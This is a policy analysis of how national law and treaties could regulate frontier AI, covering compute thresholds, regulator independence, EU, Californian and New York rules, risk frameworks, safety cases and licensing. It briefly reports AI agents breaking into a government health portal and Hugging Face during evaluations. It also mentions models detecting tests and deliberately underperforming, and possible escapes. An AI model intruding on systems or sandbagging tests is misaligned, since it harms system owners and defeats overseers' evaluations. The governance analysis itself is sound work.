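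Some national statutes refer directly to the convention's list, so they can change when the list does. Others reproduce the list in an annex, which officials or legislators then have to amend. The second method is too slow for a compute threshold that regulators may need to revise every couple of months. An AI treaty should probably require national laws to refer to the current international threshold, or at least to let a minister update the figure by regulation. Some parliaments would reasonably object to letting a foreign committee change the scope of their criminal law, which is a reason to keep the criminal offences narrow and let the threshold trigger only testing and reporting.

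### Resolution 1540

In 2004, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control their export. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution bound all UN members at once, which was quicker than waiting for each country to ratify a treaty.

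The resolution has a wider reach than Article VII but much less detail. It lists no controlled chemicals and creates no inspectorate. A committee of the Council collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that can provide it. Several governments complained at the time that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else.

Part of Resolution 1540 already applies to AI misuse. States must prohibit attempts to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and assistance with them, regardless of the tools used. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen in order to make a weapon would therefore commit a crime in any country that has complied. The developer usually would not, because releasing a model carelessly is different from knowingly assisting a particular plot. The resolution leaves out most of the conduct that an AI treaty would regulate.

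The Council could adopt a similar resolution on AI, perhaps requiring every state to make developers test their models and secure the weights. The resolution would need nine votes and no veto, and the US and China, which can each veto it, stayed out of both recent AI declarations. Even if they agreed, each country would still need a statute and people to enforce it. A resolution would therefore avoid years of ratification but depend on the same overworked ministries as the OPCW does.

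### A regulator with power and distance

A small liaison office is enough to satisfy Article VII, but it could not judge whether an AI model is safe to release. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) is a better precedent for a regulator that has to make that judgment. Its Article 8 requires each party to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

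Japan joined the convention in the 1990s and had a regulator with inspectors, statutory powers and a large rulebook. But the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power needed to cool its reactors, three of which melted down.

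The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO did not prepare for such a tsunami, and the agency knew this but did not require it to. In the 1990s, when regulators were considering whether plants needed protection against a long blackout, they asked the operators to draft the reasons it was unnecessary. The agency also failed to pass on American measures, adopted after the September 2001 attacks, that the commission thought might have prevented the accident.

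A clause requiring "effective separation" did not prevent any of this. Moving the agency to another ministry would have helped, and in 2012 Japan replaced it with a new authority attached to the environment ministry, with limits on staff returning to the bodies that promote nuclear power. But the commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise and had come to rely on the companies for it. Even independent officials have to trust an operator's calculations if they lack the expertise to follow them.

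Both weaknesses also appear in AI oversight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation sits in the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. The European Commission put its AI Office in the department that also works to build up Europe's AI sector, and the UK set up its AI Security Institute inside its technology ministry. These arrangements resemble the position of Japan's old agency, with less separation from industry promotion than Article 8 calls for in nuclear regulation, though they are not evidence that developers control any of the three bodies. The gap in knowledge is probably wider than it was in nuclear power, because AI methods change every few months and developers can pay a specialist several times a government salary.

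A public institute that tests models by agreement may see unreleased work because the developer doesn't regard it as an enforcer, and developers could become less open if the same staff could impose fines. A treaty might reasonably let a government keep its testing institute close to industry while requiring a separate body to decide on penalties. Even then, developers might hold back because they would know that the test results were going to that body.

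### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life, and to set up independent oversight with adequate powers and resources. It deals only indirectly with the severe accidents that an AI safety treaty would target.

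The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" that conform with its purpose. Each party must declare which it has chosen, but the declarations published in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show that little detail is required. Norway promises in one sentence to apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine says it will take other appropriate measures but does not name them. The EU will apply the convention through its AI Act, which is backed by regulators and penalties.

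The exceptions are also broad. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law, and national defence is outside the convention. Research on systems not yet in use is generally exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an agent that breaks into a government health portal during an internal evaluation, as OpenAI's did in Australia. It would not cover most internal training and testing, which is the stage at which supervision under a safety treaty should begin.

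As of 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the only ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, and the EU is not one of them. Until then it is a binding treaty only in form. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", because governments gain a reputation for supporting regulation while committing themselves to little at home. Signatories still have a duty under general treaty law not to defeat the convention's purpose before they ratify.

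Portfolio suggests that governments hesitate partly because ratification takes parliamentary time, and partly because entry into force would create a conference of the parties that could interpret the convention and monitor how they apply it. The second reason is more worrying for an AI safety treaty. If governments are reluctant to let a conference that cannot impose sanctions comment on a text this flexible, many will object more strongly to inspectors and compulsory pauses.

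### What the European Commission can do to a developer

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of enforcement powers that already exist. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from the models' providers. If the answers are inadequate, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model's programming interface or source code.

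The Commission can then require the company to comply with the Act. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require measures to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A company has a right to be heard, may offer binding commitments instead, and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

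Fines apply to deliberate or negligent breaches, including misleading answers and refusals to give access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, that is three-quarters of a year's revenue. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €9 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The Commission must set the fine in proportion to the breach, so it would be unlikely to ruin the start-up. In the Act as adopted in 2024, small firms get the lower of two such limits for most other breaches, but the article on general-purpose models has no similar concession.

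A fine of nine billion euros is large even for the largest companies, but a developer that expected its next model to be worth hundreds of billions might still risk it. The power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat, because the developer would lose revenue that the breach was meant to produce.

A company that sells a model in the EU must obey the Act wherever it has its headquarters, so the Commission can regulate a Californian developer without the US government's cooperation. But the developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market, and a model that it uses only for internal work may never fall under these rules. The Act also does not give the Commission an express power to stop a training run, a power that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require states to have. Only the developer's home government could easily provide it.

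### When states and provinces make the rules

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, which has not settled who may regulate them. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

The US cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach of a treaty, but under American law a president's signature is not enough to bind the states. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the US had to review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas without an act of Congress, and Texas executed Medellín, one of the prisoners.

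Congress can pass laws to carry out a treaty, as it did for the CWC in 1998. Federal prosecutors later used that statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car door and mailbox, giving her a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly indicated that it wanted to take over ordinary local crimes. An American statute for an AI treaty would therefore need to state exactly which state laws it replaces. Some other federations face greater difficulty. In Canada, which has signed the Council of Europe convention and both recent AI declarations, joining a treaty gives the federal parliament no new power over provincial matters. The convention lets federal states adjust their obligations to fit such divisions of power, which makes it easier to join but leaves gaps in its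 coverage.

The current dispute in the United States is over whether federal law should pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws. Congress has so far refused to pre-empt them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump issued an executive order that December. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

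AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House asked Congress in March to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. Opposition extends beyond Democratic states. Texas passed its own AI law with support from both parties, and Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that 36 state attorneys general oppose any broad federal override. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace conflicting state rules such as Colorado's.

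Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state laws. He seems to be right about the executive order, which can direct federal lawyers and money but cannot repeal a Colorado statute. The order can still put pressure on a state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice.

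The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

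Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline that proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. By the start of December, Congress had enacted neither version. Even if the new House passes a bill next year, Trump could veto it.

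Companies would prefer a single rulebook, and their complaint about a patchwork is reasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Other governments would also find one federal authority easier to deal with than fifty state ones. But a treaty normally sets a minimum, and a federal floor does the same. A federal ceiling would work only if it was at least as strict as the treaty. A weaker ceiling would put the US in breach nationwide, and California could not make up the difference with stricter rules. The administration's approach since December 2025 is the worst of the three for this purpose, because it attacks state rules without replacing them with a binding federal standard. The drawback of a floor is that someone, probably a court, would have to decide which state laws are "more protective".

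A statute that implements a treaty also has to last as long as the treaty does. The June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of included audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the US had joined a treaty that required those audits, a failure to renew them would have put it in breach.

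## Making risk management frameworks binding

A law that only requires developers to manage severe risks leaves them to decide what that involves. The EU, California and New York have dealt with this by having each developer write its own risk management framework and attaching legal consequences to it. How much control this gives a government depends mostly on what the framework contains and whether any official can reject it.

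### What an inspector could check

An inspector needs to compare a framework with what the company did, so the framework must name the risks it covers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, names four that every signatory must assess: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each risk needs a measurable threshold and a safeguard that the company must have in place once a model reaches that threshold. The framework should also say who decides whether to go ahead, and require a record of the tests and the decision so that the inspector doesn't have to rely on what the staff remember.

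If a framework reads "We will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing models with significant cyber capabilities," the company decides what "appropriate" and "significant" mean, so it could do almost anything and still comply. A testable version, with invented numbers, might read: "If a model breaks into three of the ten simulated company networks in our test without human help, we will not release it until an outside team has tried for 200 hours to make it assist an attack and failed. The chief risk officer will sign the decision and send it to the authority with the test logs within five days."

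Because that second version is precise, an inspector could check every part of it, and outsiders could argue about whether three networks is the right number. It could still be a bad rule, because three may be too many, or because the company may test the model so half-heartedly that it breaks into only two. The EU code tries to address half-hearted testing by requiring developers to report how they tried to bring out a model's full abilities.

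### Who can reject a framework

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who judges its adequacy | The European Commission's AI Office, against the Act | Nobody, if it covers the listed topics | Nobody yet, though the regulator can make rules |
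| Is breaking it an offence? | Not in itself | A civil violation | A civil violation |

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for doing so. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, and companies can choose whether to sign it. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Developers that don't sign have the same statutory duties and must find another way to show that they meet them. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

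The code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, comes closest to requiring testable clauses. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They promise to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in the tests. Before release, they normally send the AI Office a report that gives their reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look at the behaviour behind a score.

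The developer still chooses where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can use its powers under the Act to dispute these choices. A developer that ignores its own framework does not automatically break the law. But it would have a much harder time persuading the AI Office that it is mitigating its risks, and the Commission could fine it for breaching the Act itself.

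California took nearly the opposite approach. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to write, publish and comply with a framework if they train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

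But SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as setting thresholds, using outside assessors and managing risks from internal use. The law does not prescribe the thresholds or let any official reject them as too lax. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but it does not approve frameworks. A company that promises to withhold a model after three simulated break-ins could therefore be sued for releasing it anyway, while a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" has made a promise that is hard to break. This gives cautious companies a good reason to remove numbers from their frameworks. The ban on materially false or misleading statements probably won't help much, since vague statements are rarely false.

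New York's law was originally more demanding than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, after agreeing amendments with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's.

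The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics. This would give a court slightly more specific commitments to enforce. A later Senate bill quotes the penalty clause, under which a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

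The bigger difference is that New York gives the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced another bill with the same title, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would require this office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. An official could then find a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly. Neither state's law expressly provides for this now.

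### Promises that a company can withdraw

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for withdrawing the commitment beforehand.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, which Semafor reported that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the old pledge had been in a framework under SB 53, the company could lawfully have removed it by publishing the new text with an explanation.

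Anthropic had a serious reason for dropping the pledge. If one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses the revenue and research it needs to influence them. OpenAI had made a similar reservation in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also added regular risk reports to its policy, so outsiders lost the pledge but gained some information.

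The reasoning seems sound for a company acting alone, but it means the pledge offered the least protection when competition was closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. A government that had counted the pledge as part of its own safety regime would have lost that protection without any official deciding to remove it. The same reasoning supports a legal rule that applies to all developers, because a company loses much less by pausing if its rivals have to pause too. National law can bind the competitors within its reach, but binding the rest would require a treaty.

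The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, has a different weakness. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which could belong in an enforceable framework. But the companies wrote only that "we believe each company should implement" the controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts this with the agreements that the US committee on foreign investment negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article, whose writer worked on such agreements, argues that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment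 worded that way.

The firmest promise in the Accord is that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". A company could commit now to hiring an auditor, even though the detailed standards do not exist yet. The companies could fairly argue that it would be reckless to accept a legal duty to follow rules nobody has written, but that would justify only a short delay in accepting the duty.

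### How an international standard gets legal force

Governments that want every framework to have the same content could agree on an international standard, but each country would then have to make it binding in national law.

A parliament could copy the standard into a statute. This makes the rule easy to find and hard to dispute, but every revision needs another vote. Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had this problem with new nerve agents.

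If a statute names a particular edition of the standard, officials have to update the reference when a new edition comes out. They avoid this only if the statute refers to the standard "as amended". California's SB 53 uses a cautious version of this approach for incident reports. The state's emergency office can designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own rule. A developer can then choose to comply with state law by following that document, but breaks state law if it falls short. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules become too weak. A country could treat an international standard in the same way, which would keep a national official in charge without requiring a vote on every edition.

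The EU mostly uses a presumption of compliance. A statute sets a general duty, and regulators presume that companies following a recognised European standard have met it. Companies can use another method, but then have to show that it works. The AI Act allows such standards for general-purpose models and lets developers rely on the code of practice until the standards exist. This approach suits a fast-moving field because it leaves room for better methods. It also gives a lot of power to the committees that write the standards, and large companies can afford to send more people to those committees than anyone else.

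*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American judges can already use a voluntary standard to decide whether a developer was negligent. It cites a 1932 case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court held that this was no excuse, since a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, the fact that no other AI developer runs a test might be a poor defence for skipping it. But courts normally rule on negligence only after the damage has happened.

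Drafters can also avoid renegotiating a treaty each time the technical rules change. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, uses a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which a technical amendment that governments have adopted takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for the parties to meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold. The chairs of the EU code suggested reviewing the code about every two years and, in very rare cases, making emergency updates that could apply immediately. What the code requires also changes somewhat without amendment, because it calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations and a developer cannot keep using a test that the field has abandoned.

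### Chemical sites and nuclear standards

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin over the surrounding towns. The EU's law on major industrial accidents is named after the town, and the current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. A site with 25 tonnes of chlorine falls into the upper tier, where the operator has to write a safety report.

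The report must identify how a major accident could happen and show that the operator has taken the measures necessary to prevent one and limit its effects. It must also show that the site has a working safety management system and an emergency plan. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and earlier after a major accident or when new technical knowledge justifies it.

Under Seveso III, as under all three AI laws, the company writes the document. But a national authority must then examine it and give the operator its conclusions, and for a new site it must do so before operations begin. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the site from operating. California requires no such review. The European Commission can restrict a model after finding a problem, but it doesn't have to reach a verdict before a release. Requiring a verdict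 before release would bring a framework law close to a system of advance permission.

Seveso III works partly because chemical risks are familiar. An inspector can weigh chlorine, and engineers can calculate how far a cloud of it would drift. The directive also covers thousands of sites, so authorities have many past accidents to learn from. The chairs of the EU code expected its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, whose models change much faster than storage tanks. An AI authority could copy the directive's duty to reach a verdict, but its five-year interval between reviews would be far too long. The EU code already requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

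The IAEA's safety standards are influential even where they are not binding. They consist of broad principles, requirements that use the word "shall", and guides that use "should". Under the agency's statute, they bind the agency in its own work and bind states only in projects that the agency assists. Many national regulators still base their rules on them, and teams of foreign experts use them to assess a country's regulator when its government invites a review.

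After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to strengthen the duty to prevent accidents and limit their effects, including at existing plants. Governments could not agree on the amendment, so in February 2015 they adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration, under which national rules should take the IAEA's standards into account. Meanwhile, the IAEA revised its requirements in response to the accident and published the new versions in 2016 without needing any country to ratify them.

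That is a strong argument for keeping technical content out of an AI treaty, but Japan's old nuclear regulator had access to the same standards as other countries' regulators before 2011, and they did not prevent its failures. A treaty could close this gap by requiring each national authority to judge frameworks against the current international standard and to publish its reasons whenever it accepts one that falls short.

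### If nobody can measure the risk

All of this assumes that a framework can contain meaningful thresholds, which there are good reasons to doubt. In the Netherlands, planners can keep homes away from places where a person's chance of being killed by a chemical accident exceeds one in a million per year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that testers cannot anticipate every way a model could do harm. A fixed limit might therefore stop a harmless model, or allow a dangerous one that happened to score low.

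The objection is right about limits on the probability of disaster, but it is weaker against limits based on what a model has been shown to do. If a model has broken into three simulated networks, a regulator can require stronger safeguards without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The difficulty is mainly with a model that stays below every threshold, because its low score may reflect a poor test.

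A safety case requires the developer to argue that its system is safe, give evidence for each step of the argument and state its assumptions. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and nuclear regulators use them too. Kierans and colleagues think better catalogues of AI risks have made it easier to adapt the method to AI.

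A developer that wants to show that its model will not help an amateur make a pathogen might first argue that the model doesn't know enough, citing poor test results even though the testers tried hard to get good ones. If a later model does well on the same tests, that argument fails. The developer then has to rely on its safeguards, perhaps by showing that its filters stopped skilled attackers for several weeks and that the weights would be hard to steal. A reviewer can accept one step and reject another without estimating the overall risk as a single number. The EU code similarly requires developers to justify a release and state what would undermine the justification.

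Loss of control is harder, because the model may distort the evidence. The code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. A developer whose safety case rests on good behaviour during testing would then have to show that the model could not tell it was being tested, or that other controls would contain it if it behaved differently afterwards. Developers may well be unable to show either for their most capable models. Even then, the safety case is useful because it exposes the gap before release.

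Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has at least as strong a reason to assume its system is safe. AI developers can also copy much of the required language from METR's free template framework (2025), which is based mainly on the EU code.

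A safety case is therefore only as reliable as the official scrutiny it receives. In 2025 the chairs of the EU code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to bring its recruitment and pay closer to those of the UK's institute. The law must also specify what happens when officials remain unconvinced that a model is safe. SB 53 allows the developer to release the model anyway, provided it follows its own framework. Under the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the developer would have to wait, which would sometimes delay a useful model that was safe but could not yet be proven so.

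## Licensing model developers

A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts, and an authority can attach conditions to it, suspend it or withdraw it. Unlike California's SB 53, a licensing law would prevent a developer from releasing a model until the authority approved it, and the developer would bear any losses from the delay. As of December 2026, no known national law requires a licence to develop or release a frontier model.

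### What a licence could cover

A state could license the developer itself, as it licenses a bank. Officials would check who owns the company, how it protects its weights, whether its safety staff can stop a project, and whether it could pay for damage. One decision would cover many models, which suits an authority with few staff. But a well-run company can still train a model that does something nobody predicted.

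A licence for each large training run would apply before there are any weights to steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests introducing this requirement in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering expected capabilities, security and planned tests, and eventually they might need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The licensing authority would then have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Belfield acknowledges that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

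A licensing scheme can easily leave out internal use. A developer's staff may use a new model for months for coding, research and testing before any customer sees it. OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal in June and into Hugging Face in July during the company's own evaluations, so a licence that applied only to public release would not have prevented either intrusion.

Officials have the most evidence just before a public release, when they can test the finished model. Under what Belfield calls release gate regulation, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. But by then the developer has spent its money and will push hard for approval. A developer should need one permission to offer the model online and another to publish its weights, because it can shut down an online service but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

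### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a developer plans its next model in a country that licenses all of these activities. It already has a licence as an organisation. Its application for the training run states the planned compute, the data centre, the security measures, the tools and internet access the model will have during training, and the tests the developer will carry out while training is under way.

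*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this step in detail. For medium-sized training runs, a government would send a new international agency all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and let the agency's staff inspect the data under supervision. The agency would approve some small changes to the procedure in advance, so that the developer did not have to stop for each one. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, and a government could only appeal against excessive delay.

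Before the training run, most evidence is indirect. The developer can show how smaller models trained the same way performed, and let outsiders try to break out of the computer environment where the new model will train. Before internal use or release, officials can test the actual model, and the developer can submit a full safety case.

The authority might allow the run on condition that the developer pauses for tests after each quarter of the planned compute, keeps the model off the open internet, prevents any employee from copying the weights alone, and reports any escape within 72 hours. The licence should also state which results would end the run, so that the authority and the developer don't have to negotiate after each bad result.

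Inspectors would compare the compute a developer declared with the data centre's records, read the training logs and interview staff. They would also need copies of the model from different stages of training, because the developer could otherwise show them a weaker version than the one it uses. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let the agency request these copies.

If something goes wrong, the authority must be able to suspend the licence within hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out sensible rules for emergency orders under the US FRONTIER Act, although the Act would not license developers. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew a final order only after a new finding. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get a quick hearing,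 at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The authority would permanently withdraw the licences of developers that lie to it or keep breaking their conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not carry out very large training runs without a cryptographic licence. That licence could expire after a set time, so the authority could withdraw it by not issuing another. This would make it hard for a developer to ignore the authority, but only if its data centres used such chips. A finished model could still run on older chips, so the authority would also have to order the developer to delete the weights or lock them away, and check that it had done so.

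### The nuclear sequence

No plant covered by the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) may operate without a licence. Article 7 of the text published by the IAEA requires each party to have systems for licensing and inspection, and to be able to enforce the terms of a licence, including by suspending, modifying or revoking it. Article 2 defines a licence as giving the applicant responsibility for siting, designing, building, commissioning, operating or decommissioning a plant. The IAEA's draft guide on licensing (2026) covers the process from contacts before the application until the regulator releases the site from its control.

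If AI licensing followed the stages of nuclear licensing, siting would correspond to choosing the data centre and its security, and construction would correspond to training. Commissioning, in which nuclear operators load fuel and raise the power in steps, could correspond to testing a model in isolation before giving it more tools. Operation would include both internal use and public release. Decommissioning would mean deleting or securing the weights.

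The comparison with nuclear reactors fails in two places. First, unlike a reactor, which cannot melt down before it has fuel, a model can do damage during training, because developers now train models partly by letting them carry out tasks with software tools. An AI authority would therefore have to supervise training as closely as a nuclear regulator supervises a running reactor. Second, a regulator can oversee a reactor's decommissioning because it knows where the reactor is, but once the developer or a thief has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy.

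*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests American nuclear licensing as a model for AI, along with aircraft certification and drug approval. US companies traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. In 1989 the US regulator added a combined licence, partly because investors were afraid of paying for a finished plant they could not run. AI developers would similarly fear paying for an expensive training run and then being unable to release the model. But nobody can yet calculate how a model will behave, as engineers can fairly well for an approved reactor design, so an AI authority should still decide separately after training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* would have developers make the safety case for release before development begins. That seems too early for a full case, though a developer could say in advance which test results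 would make it stop.

Article 9 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) requires each party to ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation. An AI treaty needs the same rule. If a licensed model disabled a hospital network, the developer should not be able to use the government's approval as a defence, though the government might still be held responsible for its own mistake in approving the model.

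### Measuring a training run

Most proposals use training compute to decide who needs permission. For a standard language model, a simple estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

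Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches Meta's published figure.

Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold and can argue that its model is an exception, but it does not need permission to continue. Llama 3.1 falls below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used 10<sup>26</sup> as its threshold for reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January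 2025.

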